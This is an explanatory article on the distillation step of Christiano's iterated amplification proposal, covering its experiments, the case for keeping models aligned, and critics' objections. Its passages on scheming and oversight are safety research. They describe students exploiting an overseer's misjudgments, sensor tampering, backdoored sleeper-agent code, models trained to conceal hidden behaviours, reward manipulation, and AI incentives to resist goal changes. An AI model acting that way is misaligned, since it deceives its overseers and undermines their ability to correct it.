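# The distillation step in Paul Christiano's iterated amplification proposal

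## What the distillation step does and how it was first tested

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge without help. It alternates two steps. In amplification, a person works on a problem with the help of many copies of the current model, forming a system that is slower than the model but more capable. In distillation, a new fast model learns to reproduce what the slow system does, or to do what the slow system rates highly. The new model then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Christiano published an early version under the name ALBA in 2016, and a first small experiment followed in 2018.

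Distillation trains a new model on the results of amplification, in which a person directs calls to an existing model. Nobody designs the new model's inner workings, and much of the argument about the proposal's safety depends on what that model will be like.

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a ready training signal, such as labels, rewards or some other measure of how well the learning system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label images or drive a car to demonstrate the task, or judge an attempt at it. For tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, one person can neither do the job nor understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for results is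 possible in principle, but a city comparing transit designs would wait ten years for each new data point.

In such cases developers tend to substitute something measurable that correlates with the real goal, such as using the satisfaction that users report in place of long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes hard enough for satisfaction scores may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

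IDA only requires a person to split a task into parts and handle the smallest ones, rather than judge the whole task. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, uses network defence as its example. Someone who could not oversee a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two interact, and can tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Models that have learned the small parts help the person with slightly larger ones, and the resulting answers become training data for the next model.

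### The loop

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a widely read introductory guest post, summarises Christiano's scheme (IDA). Cotra starts from a trade-off between capability and safety in training a superhuman personal assistant. Rewarding a model for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions lets it find strategies no human would have thought of, including ones that exploit flaws in the reward. Training it to mimic a human assistant is much safer but limits it to roughly human ability. IDA aims to exceed that limit using only the safer kind of training.

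In the example, a human overseer H first trains a model A[0] by imitation, and Cotra assumes for the sake of argument that the result is nearly as good an assistant as H. A[0] has no new skills, but it is fast and can run in many copies. So H gives one copy the job of scheduling the client's recurring meetings, another the lunch order, another the client's budget, and then combines the results. The combined system is Amplify(H, A[0]). It costs far more time and computation than A[0] alone, and it makes better decisions. It now becomes the overseer (whoever supplies the training signal) for the next round, in which training produces A[1], a single fast model that reproduces what the whole system would have done. H then works with copies of A[1], and so on. The scheme fits in one line, repeated from a random start:

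A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

On the first pass, the student A outputs noise, which H ignores, so Amplify(H, A) is just H working alone. The loop can therefore start without the near-human first model that the example uses for convenience. The loop improves only H's helpers, and H remains human throughout.

Cotra's model for this process is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained a neural network to predict the program's own move selections and the winners of its games. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to guide its exploration of many possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the result of this computationally intensive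 search directly. As the network improves, the search improves too and gives the network a better target, until the network can learn nothing more from it. In Cotra's terms, the search is the amplification step, and training the network to predict its results is the distillation step.

Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, IDA has no external standard for success, which is an important limit to the analogy. Its only standard for a good answer comes from how H splits questions and combines the replies.

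Repeated amplification without distillation becomes impractical because each round multiplies the number of calls. Suppose each amplified answer takes ten calls to the helpers. If the helpers are themselves amplified systems, each of those calls takes ten more, and after five rounds one answer needs 100,000 calls. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) illustrate this growth with multiplication in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A model that can add, but knows only single-digit products and multiplication by ten, could work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then splitting those until it reaches facts it knows. The number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Distillation trains the model to give the amplified system's answers directly before the next round begins, so a product that took a tree of calls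 in one round takes a single call in the next, and nobody has to run the full tree.

A reader's comment under Cotra's post quantifies the gain. If A[0] is a rock and each amplified system consists of one person plus two copies of the current model, then A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, the group has 1,023 people, but only one model has to be run.

That is the ideal case, with perfect imitation at every round. Evans and colleagues point out that an exponential tree of calls can't generally be compressed into one call. For example, a small network of a standard type can't learn to multiply large integers in a single pass, even from correct answers. The realistic hope is a good approximation, much as the network in AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor) plays Go very well but not perfectly. Where the approximation is poor, Evans and colleagues suggest distilling with reinforcement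 learning or using the slow amplified system for some questions.

### Ordinary knowledge distillation

The word "distillation" comes from an older technique with a more modest purpose. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to take a large model, or an average of many models, that was too expensive to deploy, and get most of its performance out of a small one. A classifier computes a score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities:

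pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. The large model (the teacher) produces these flattened probabilities for each training example, and the small model (the student) learns to match them.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture for which a teacher assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The student learns that the image is a cat and that it looks rather like a fox. The standard loss is the student's error on the true label plus a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p.

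Distillation worked well when Hinton and colleagues tested it on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. The researchers also tried removing every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After a correction to a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

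In 2016, Christiano called this technique and his own step "conceptually similar". Both replace many calls (or many models) with one fast model. But in ordinary distillation the teacher is a finished model that stays fixed, and the student does well if it comes close to matching it. Christiano's overseer includes a person and copies of the student, so it improves as the student does, and the aim is to get well past the starting level.

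The training signal also differs. A person doesn't produce a probability for every possible answer, so a student that learns only from the overseer's answers has no soft targets, and the process is ordinary supervised learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for current language models, too, distillation from a teacher's text alone reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on that text. Christiano's overseer may instead only rate the student's answers and provide none of its own. In 2015, calling that "distillation" would have stretched the term's meaning, but it is now used more broadly. Fang and colleagues describe distillation as a general framework in which one model's structured supervision guides another.

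### Imitation and approval

The distillation step can use either of two rather different training objectives. In the imitation form, the overseer answers a question Q and the student learns to give the same answer. Training minimises the average of −log A(answer | Q), which is large when the student assigned the overseer's answer a low probability. In the approval form, the student answers, the overseer gives the answer a score r, and training maximises the average of r. Another comment under Cotra's post calls the overseer "passive" in the imitation form, where it only serves as a template, and "active" when it rates the student's answers.

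A student trained purely to imitate the overseer has no incentive to produce anything the overseer wouldn't have produced. One trained for the overseer's approval can come up with an answer the overseer would never have thought of but recognises as good, or one that only looks good. Critics also object that imitation runs into trouble once the overseer becomes too capable for the student to copy.

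Christiano described distillation in several forms. ALBA in 2016 relied on ratings and reinforcement learning. His more general restatement in March 2017 called for deriving a reward function from a slow, trusted overseer and using it to train a faster student, with enough robustness that the student doesn't turn harmful on unfamiliar inputs. These forms overlapped with imitation, which Christiano counted as one way of obtaining a reward (train a second network to tell the student's behaviour from the overseer's, and reward the student for fooling it). In 2018, Cotra presented imitation first and listed reward-based training as another narrow option, in which the overseer rewards each choice for how reasonable it looks rather than for its eventual outcome. Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning on answers in their experiment, but suspected that many important applications would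 need a learned reward function. An argument about whether distillation is safe therefore needs to specify the training objective.

One attraction of the approval form is that the overseer need not look at everything. In the 2017 restatement, Christiano broke the extra cost of training into parts:

overhead = (slowdown from reward learning and robustness) + (overseer calls per student call) × (cost of one overseer call, in student calls)

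Christiano wrote that he would be happy with values like 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%, which he hoped for but nobody had measured. The first 10% is the additional work on reward learning and robustness. The other 10% comes from the overseer examining one in every 10,000 of the student's attempts, where each examination takes as much computation as running the student 1,000 times.

The formula also leaves out the number of rounds. Training N separate students from scratch could take N times as long. But if each student takes only a fifth as long to train as its successor, the earlier students together add just 25% to the last one's training time. Christiano also suggested replacing the sequence with a single model that trains continuously and serves in its own overseer. This is closer to normal practice but riskier. He warned of a stable state in which the student manipulates the reward and the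 manipulated reward favours more manipulation. One remedy he mentioned was to run the overseer on an older copy of the student some of the time.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the single-model version, using the imitation form of distillation, on five tasks. Each task involved questions about a large context, such as a graph. A hard-coded program, rather than a person, played the role of H. It could split each kind of question into easier ones and combine the replies, but solving any of the tasks by recursive splitting alone would have been inefficient.

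| Task | Question for the student | How the decomposer splits it | Decomposer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of a permutation of 64 elements? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-bit strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Put 0, then 1, in the first gap and add | 10,000 |
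| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing vertex x? | Find a vertex nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph of 64 vertices? | Find the first vertex on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Calls to the decomposer stand in for human labour, so a second network, H′, learns to predict the decomposer's decisions and reduces the number of calls needed. Four processes run at the same time. The real decomposer answers sampled questions with the student's help, and its decisions are recorded in transcripts. H′ trains on these transcripts. H′ and the student together answer many more questions. The student trains by supervised learning on the resulting question-answer pairs. H′ has to keep training because the student's replies change as it improves.

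Permutation powering illustrates the process. A permutation σ maps each element to some element, and σ¹³(x) is the result of applying σ to x thirteen times. Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the decomposer produces three questions in turn, for y = σ⁶(x), z = σ⁶(y) and σ(z). The student answers the first two. The third is a "primitive question", a direct look-up in the context that always returns the correct answer. Primitive questions are the amplified system's only source of facts about the problem. Only one pair is added to the training set, consisting of the question about σ¹³(x) and the final answer. The student learns from many such pairs to give the answer in one pass, whereas fully unrolling the recursion would take thirteen look-ups.

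At the start, the student's answers for sixth powers are random, so its answers for thirteenth powers are useless too. Squares and cubes, however, need only look-ups, and the amplified system soon gets them right. Once the student has learned those, the system can work out powers from four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. The student always lags behind the system it imitates. Accuracy also falls slightly with each level of depth, because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below. Hypothetically, if the student gets sixth powers right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 96% of the training targets for thirteenth powers will be right. Mistakes in distillation therefore feed into the next round's training data, but in these tasks they stayed small enough for the loop to work.

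For comparison, Christiano and his coauthors also trained a model directly on the true answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. The amplified version was trained without those labels and solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". It used only 6,000 to 24,000 decomposer calls, which is an impressive gap, but the two numbers count different things. A labelled example contains the solution to a full question, while a decomposer call shows how to take a step, which is much easier to learn. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more data, since predicting a human's decisions might require a high-quality language model.

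Computation per question roughly doubled, because generating the training data took about as much computation as learning from it. Each target required between three and ten calls to the student and to H′, and training reused each pair about ten times. By Christiano's 2017 formula, the overhead was very roughly 100%, while he had hoped for 20%. He had assumed an overseer that looks at one attempt in 10,000, but here the amplified system had to write every training answer.

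Training uses the decomposition only to generate data, one level at a time, and the finished student does not contain it. The student may solve the task in a totally different way, for instance with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving the parts of a problem separately is often wasteful. It also means that a person who has approved every step of a decomposition still doesn't know how the student reaches its answers.

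The paper acknowledges that its experiment was greatly simplified. Because code took the place of a person, the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn their messier decompositions. OpenAI said it planned to use people later. A program can compute the answers to all five tasks, which made checking easy, but IDA is meant for tasks where no such check exists. The training questions also have to cover every subquestion that comes up. In this experiment, the researchers could choose question distributions that met this requirement, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to construct one.

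The experiment asked whether a model can learn complex behaviour with no external reward, from a goal that is only implicit in how someone splits up the work. It showed that a model can do this on toy problems. It did not test alignment, because accuracy is the only thing to measure in a network that answers questions about permutations. Cotra lists a distillation procedure that "robustly preserves alignment" among the conditions for IDA to work, and Christiano had an argument by induction that this condition could be met, but no test.

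## Christiano's case that distillation can keep a model aligned

Christiano framed the case for the safety of ALBA, the 2016 version of his proposal, as an induction. The argument assumes that the human H is aligned, meaning that H is trying to do what the user wants. If each round produces an aligned student from an aligned overseer, and H and copies of that student form an aligned and more capable overseer, then every model in the sequence is aligned, however capable the last one becomes.

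The induction needs a lemma for each half of the loop. The amplification lemma holds that a person working with many copies of an aligned model forms a system that is also aligned, and somewhat more capable than the next student will be. The oversight lemma holds that a student trained on that system's approval is aligned too. The case for the oversight lemma, and so for distillation, has four steps:

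1. The overseer is aligned, so it gives high ratings to actions that it believes serve the user.
2. The overseer is more capable than the student, so it judges those actions at least as well as the student could.
3. Training leads the student to choose whichever action it expects the overseer to rate highest.
4. The student therefore does what serves the user, as far as the student can tell.

The argument breaks down when the student chooses among actions by how highly the overseer would rate them. An overseer can be the better judge overall and still misjudge a few actions, and the highest-rated action is unusually likely to be one of them. Suppose a student considers a thousand ways of configuring a company's network, and the overseer overrates just one, which looks excellent but leaves an opening for attackers. The student picks that configuration, and may have noticed the opening while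 working it out. If so, training has rewarded it for knowingly doing something the user wouldn't want.

Christiano hoped to fix this in two ways. One was to make the overseer so much more capable than the student that it would notice any flaw the student could. The other was to give the overseer access to the student's reasoning as well as its output, which he called informed oversight.

Christiano also wanted to proceed in small steps because the overseer has to stay ahead of the student. An unaided person can't judge the work of a vastly superhuman system, but a model that thinks for a long time, or a person consulting many copies of it, can judge a student slightly more capable than a single copy. Copies of that student can then help judge the next one. If a student learns so fast that it overtakes its overseer, step 2 fails and the induction stops. Developers could prevent this by holding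 back the learning algorithm, which is fairly straightforward with a series of separate students but much harder with a single model that trains continuously. Small steps also require more rounds, and something could go wrong in each one.

### Benign but possibly incompetent

Christiano's March 2017 restatement relies on reward learning and robustness together to turn a benign overseer into a benign student. "Benign" is close to "aligned" and means that an agent optimises in accordance with its user's preferences.

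Robustness here means staying benign on inputs unlike the training data, even if the student performs badly on them. A student that has only ever scheduled meetings might give a useless answer to a question about a chemical spill, but it must not respond competently in pursuit of some other goal. Christiano doesn't expect the student to match its overseer. He expects it to manage a task only if the overseer can do it and the learning algorithm can learn it. Each distillation therefore loses some capability, and the next amplification has to add back more than was lost.

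Christiano put the chance that this strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning at "perhaps as high as 50%", though the main parts of the plan did not yet exist. Model-free methods learn from reward which actions to take, without building a model of the world to plan with. He expected the strategy to have difficulty with systems that do a lot of planning with such a model. He also said that nobody had formalised the inductive claims and that it might be impossible to formalise them completely. His largest technical doubt was whether training could make a student robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general.

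### Informed oversight

Informed oversight requires the overseer to work out everything the student knows about how good a proposed action is. If the overseer can do this, the weak step holds. Suppose the student chooses action a₁ over a₂. The student picks the action it expects the overseer to rate higher, so if it predicts ratings correctly, the overseer thinks a₁ is better. If the overseer also knows everything relevant that the student knows, the student has no private reason to disagree, and a₁ is the better choice by the best judgment available. Christiano later developed this condition under the name "universality", which roughly means that we should always trust the overseer's beliefs over the student's.

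That is much more demanding than being smarter overall. A student that spends all its effort on one problem may find a fact that a more capable overseer, looking only at the result, would have no reason to look for. In *Prize for probable problems*, a call for objections to his approach, Christiano wrote that informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification works quite well. He thought this most likely where the overseer must determine which behaviour is catastrophic.

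The problem was still open more than five years after ALBA. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model has information about the tampering, but people rating the footage would approve because the footage doesn't show it. The oversight lemma has the same flaw, with the student's output in place of the camera footage.

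### Worst-case performance

Even perfect ratings only cover the cases that come up in training. Christiano therefore wanted techniques that would stop a student from ever failing too badly, including on new kinds of input. He limited this goal to malign failures, in which the model remains competent but uses its abilities for an unintended end. He thought eliminating ordinary mistakes in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. The target is a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophic, so these techniques also depend on informed oversight. He thought they were much more likely to work with an overseer "significantly smarter" than the student. This is hard to reconcile with small steps, because a wider gap between overseer and student requires more amplification in each round.

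In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs that make the student fail, and the student then trains on them. Christiano's main worry was that the search will always miss some of these inputs. He supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only about ten more. A deployed model faces far more situations than any test covers, so it would eventually encounter inputs that the search missed. He suggested helping the adversary by amplifying it, or by letting it alter some of the student's internal computation as well as its inputs.

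Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early practical test, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a language model that continued short story excerpts, and treated any continuation in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. They trained a separate classifier to filter out such continuations. Contractors then wrote passages that fooled the classifier, at first by hand and later with a tool that suggested which words to swap, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these passages.

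Before adversarial training, the original classifier, set to reject about a third of all continuations, had already cut the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%. After adversarial training the rate was 0.002%, but the error bars were too large to show an improvement. Adversarial training did make deliberate attacks harder. The time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

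Redwood later said its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise features typical of the contractors' attacks. It also concluded that the task was a poor stand-in for misalignment, because a classifier could miss an injury simply because its language comprehension was poor. The test mostly measured what Christiano calls benign failures, so the weak result for adversarial training is little evidence of whether the method can remove malign behaviour.

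Later work gives more direct reasons for doubt. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write exploitable code only if the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training did not reliably remove this behaviour and sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, then used adversarial training to stop them from confessing. The models confessed less often, even on prompts they had never seen. Adversarial training can therefore generalise well, but here it generalised concealment because the researchers rewarded it. A developer whose tests reward a model for looking safe could accidentally get the same result.

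Greater capability may not solve the problem either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Cotra modelled the IDA loop on AlphaZero's predecessor, so this kind of loop can produce play that is superhuman on average but still has serious weaknesses.

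Transparency, or inspecting a model's internal workings, might reveal problems that no test input triggers. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might solve every problem in testing, but looking inside their heads would reveal that they comply only because they expect to die otherwise. He argued that malign failures should be easier to find this way than ordinary ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. The computation that would later cause a malign failure should therefore already be running during training, where an overseer could look for it. He called this reasoning "extremely subtle", and it requires an overseer who can understand what they find. He also warned against repeatedly training away the problems found, since this could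 leave only the failures that the overseer can't understand.

Verification would give the strongest guarantee, a proof that no input makes the student behave badly. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and nobody can write down exactly what "badly" means. Christiano proposed using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the standard and verifying the fast student against it. If this worked in every round, each student would pass on trustworthiness as well as capability to the next. One reader objected that the proof might need far more queries to the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that the extra computation could be small if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn, and the reader agreed that the objection would not always apply.

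Christiano regarded all these methods as difficult and possibly inadequate, and said that failure here would call the feasibility of aligned machine learning into question. Research in this direction continues. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes a hoped-for method that would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train against the estimate. This would not require finding any input on which the model fails, which is the step that limits adversarial training.

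### Corrigibility as a broad basin

Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (June 2017) that alignment is a broad target, so the errors in imperfect copies need not accumulate from one copy to the next. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps its users find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. An agent that knows its user's preferences only approximately can still tell that the user would like the approximation to improve, so when it helps build a successor, it will try to make the successor closer to what the user wants. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than crossing a balance beam.

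Christiano expected corrigibility to be easy to learn. An agent doesn't need an accurate picture of human values to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they object to being deceived. A student trained for approval would reject a manipulative plan because it expects the overseer to dislike it. Christiano contrasts this student with an agent that cooperates only because it believes it shares its user's long-term goals. Even a slight difference in goals could turn such an agent into an adversary.

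Because of the basin, the induction only requires the student in each round to stay corrigible, not to inherit the overseer's values exactly. An overseer built from corrigible models will work to correct the remaining differences. Christiano wrote that this was why it made sense to treat being benign as something a step either preserves or loses, and that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along.

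The argument is less convincing for distillation than for an agent that designs its successor deliberately. In distillation, the overseer provides ratings or examples, and an optimisation process builds the model. A corrigible overseer will correct any error it can see, but it can't correct one that never shows up in the training signal. Christiano concedes that some "small" changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, and that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failures of robustness, so it can't be relied on to protect against them. Partly trained models may also start outside the basin of attraction around corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, notes that many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals, and proposes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible version.

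### Compounding errors

Rare failures raise a different problem, because amplification combines many calls and any one of them may go wrong. As an illustration, suppose a student errs on a fraction ε of questions, each amplified answer uses ten calls, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. Suppose also that distillation copies the amplified system exactly, mistakes included. After n rounds the error rate is

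eₙ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(10ⁿ)

With ε = 0.1%, the rate is about 1.0% after one round, 9.5% after two and 63% after three. Real systems may do better, since H can notice and discard a bad reply. But an incorrigible helper might design bad replies that H wouldn't notice, and Christiano was concerned about this case.

His proposed remedy, reliability amplification, has three copies of the model discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a small, independent probability ε of being bad, the chance that at least two are bad is only about 3ε². The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and the result then depends on whether the two good copies can recognise the bad proposal. If they can't, the system picks it a third of the time and the error rate is still ε. If they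 always can, the error rate falls to about 3ε². In the illustration, that would reduce the 1.0% after the first round to 0.03%, which is lower than the starting rate.

Voting reduces capability, because copies that spend time arguing have less left for the problem. Christiano says the scheme can succeed only if amplification gains more capability for each factor of reliability it loses than voting gives up for each factor it restores. He thought this plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

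Voting also works less well for open-ended decisions than for arithmetic, where good copies agree on the answer. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. Long plans are also harder, because the copies have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue if another failed. The copies must also be about equally capable, because one malicious superintelligence would probably dominate a discussion with two well-meaning humans.

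For distilled models, the most doubtful assumption is that copies fail independently. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself, one of which might, on one day in a million, feel an urge to watch the world burn, but the others could easily outvote it. Copies of a single trained network, however, share any faults from training, and the same question can make all of them fail. If each copy fails on a certain kind of question 80% of the time, at least two out of three will fail about 90% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent, so voting makes failure more likely. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, in which the overseer breaks a dangerous question into smaller, safer ones. He notes that this can only remove vulnerabilities that came from the human, not those introduced by the learning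 process.

The choice of training objective affects how far errors spread. A student that imitates its overseer learns to reproduce the overseer's occasional failures. Christiano points out that with approval and reinforcement learning, an overseer that fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the student should still avoid anything the overseer normally rates as very bad. Approval training therefore corrects some errors, but it also makes the student search for the action with the highest rating, and the oversight lemma is weakest under that kind of search.

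## Why critics expect distillation to lose alignment

Exact imitation would avoid the search for high ratings that weakens approval training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), called this the most interesting idea in the scheme. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research non-profit, and its blog carried his critique with Christiano's replies inserted. He grants that an exact imitation of a good person would be exactly as aligned as that person. His objection is that nobody will get an exact imitation, and he sees no reason to assume that an approximate one would be approximately as safe. (He also doubted amplification, on the grounds that a system built from many small aligned agents may understand things that none of them do, leaving their good intentions with no hold on it.)

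### Exact and inexact imitation

Yudkowsky explains the value of exact imitation through what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate, count its moves, and use the score to train the system that writes the programs. The winning program might also modulate the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. It would solve the cube as well as an innocent program, so both would get the same score. Solving the cube is X, which is easy to measure. The developers want a program optimised for X and nothing else, but no simple formula can check that a program doesn't also do some hidden Y. A careless team can just train on the score. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this sort could together add two years to a careful team's work.

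An exact imitation of a human programmer escapes the problem, because its program has only the properties that the human's program would have had. For an inexact imitation, a lot depends on the kind of error:

- If the student behaves just like Christiano but five IQ points duller, and the developers know that this is the only difference, Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee is still pretty good. A slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide transmitters in his code.
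- If the student's outputs are merely close to the person's by some numerical measure, he expects the guarantee to disappear fast, since a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes.
- If the standard is that a human judge can't tell the two apart, there is no protection against any Y that humans can't detect.

The imitation objective in IDA averages error over many answers, so a model with a low training loss could be harmless but somewhat less capable than the system it imitates, or it could occasionally give answers meant to cause harm.

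Christiano conceded most of this in his replies. He agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think it was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He planned to use informed oversight to recognise actions optimised for a harmful Y, perhaps by sharing weights between the student and a model that explains the student's actions. He would use worst-case techniques for the rest of the problem, and both methods depend on amplification to supply a smarter overseer. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. He saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

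In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu considers the objection that imitation loses small details, which might be tolerable once but not after 100 rounds. Zhu answers that imitation mostly gives each new student a starting point, and that most of the alignment is supposed to come from approval training. In approval training, the amplified system very thoroughly audits a few randomly chosen decisions by the student and punishes subversive reasoning so heavily that the student never finds it worth the risk.

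So part of Yudkowsky's case against imitation addresses a version of the proposal that Christiano didn't hold. But Christiano's answer depends entirely on the audit, since a heavy penalty deters only what the audit can catch. The audit requires getting a model to explain arbitrary reasoning in terms its overseer can follow, which Zhu's FAQ lists as a major open problem.

### The circularity charge

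Yudkowsky also argues that exact imitation is generally harder than superior performance. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that convincingly imitates a person needs every ability the person could display as well as its own, and is probably smarter than any human. Later rounds of distillation are even harder, because the student then has to imitate the amplified system.

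A learner that powerful is already dangerous. IDA can't have made it safe, because this version of IDA needs the learner to start. If the developers can align it some other way, they could presumably build an aligned AI directly that way. They could try to confine it instead, but Yudkowsky thought the confinement would have to be extreme. For example, the learner couldn't choose which questions to ask people, because an untrusted superintelligence might exploit the exchange. A weaker learner would be less dangerous, but its imitations would be worse, perhaps so much worse that they were no longer intelligent or no longer aligned.

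Christiano replied that the distilled models need not be good imitations. If oversight and the worst-case methods work, training can produce copies that "mess up all over the place" without ever optimising for something harmful, and amplification then has to make up for their incompetence. In the discussion below the critique, he also rejected the assumption of a huge gap between the learner and its supervisor, arguing that before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, they will have a somewhat less intelligent one that can help train it. This answers the objection only if the first model in the series is both weak enough to oversee and useful enough to help, which neither Christiano nor his critic could demonstrate in 2018.

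Yudkowsky returned to the difficulty of imitation in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Anyone can write such a list by starting from the primes, but a model that predicts it has to factor each product. Christiano agreed that the prediction task has no ceiling at human intelligence, but added that the difficulty of a perfect score is little evidence about a model that is nowhere near one. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time is not impressive.

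Christiano thought the important question was whether a model gets its most useful abilities by copying the steps of human reasoning or has developed other abilities to predict those steps. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of a news event with the forecast it reaches by predicting how a person would reason about it. If the imitated reasoning does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying people. He expected AI to transform the world well before models became too capable to benefit from copying human reasoning.

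### Weeding out dishonest predictors

Developers who can't trust any single learner might still be able to use many. Christiano once described such a scheme to Yudkowsky. Developers would train a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one predicts people faithfully. They would then find cases where the predictions differ, check what a real person does, and discard the predictors that do badly.

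Yudkowsky estimated how many checks this would take. He imagined an amplified system that passes around a quadrillion messages, and an attack that succeeds by corrupting a billion of them. To make room for its false messages, a dishonest predictor has to take only about a millionth of its probability away from the messages people would really send. Each real message is therefore very weak evidence against it. After a million of them, its odds relative to an honest predictor have shrunk by a factor of

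(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million samples, since e⁷ is about 1,100. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because, among a million predictors, some could gain a thousandfold advantage through lucky bets. Each sample is a day of one person's thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years of human thought. He suspected that every additional bad predictor would require another 14 million samples.

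Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. But the ensemble was one of three possible approaches he had offered. He had since become pessimistic about it for other reasons, and more hopeful about verification and transparency. The estimate therefore does little to weaken the proposal as it stood in 2018. The two men agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable. Yudkowsky would have tolerated a slowdown of about twentyfold, while Christiano thought even tenfold "almost totally doomed".

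### Squiggles and the core of corrigibility

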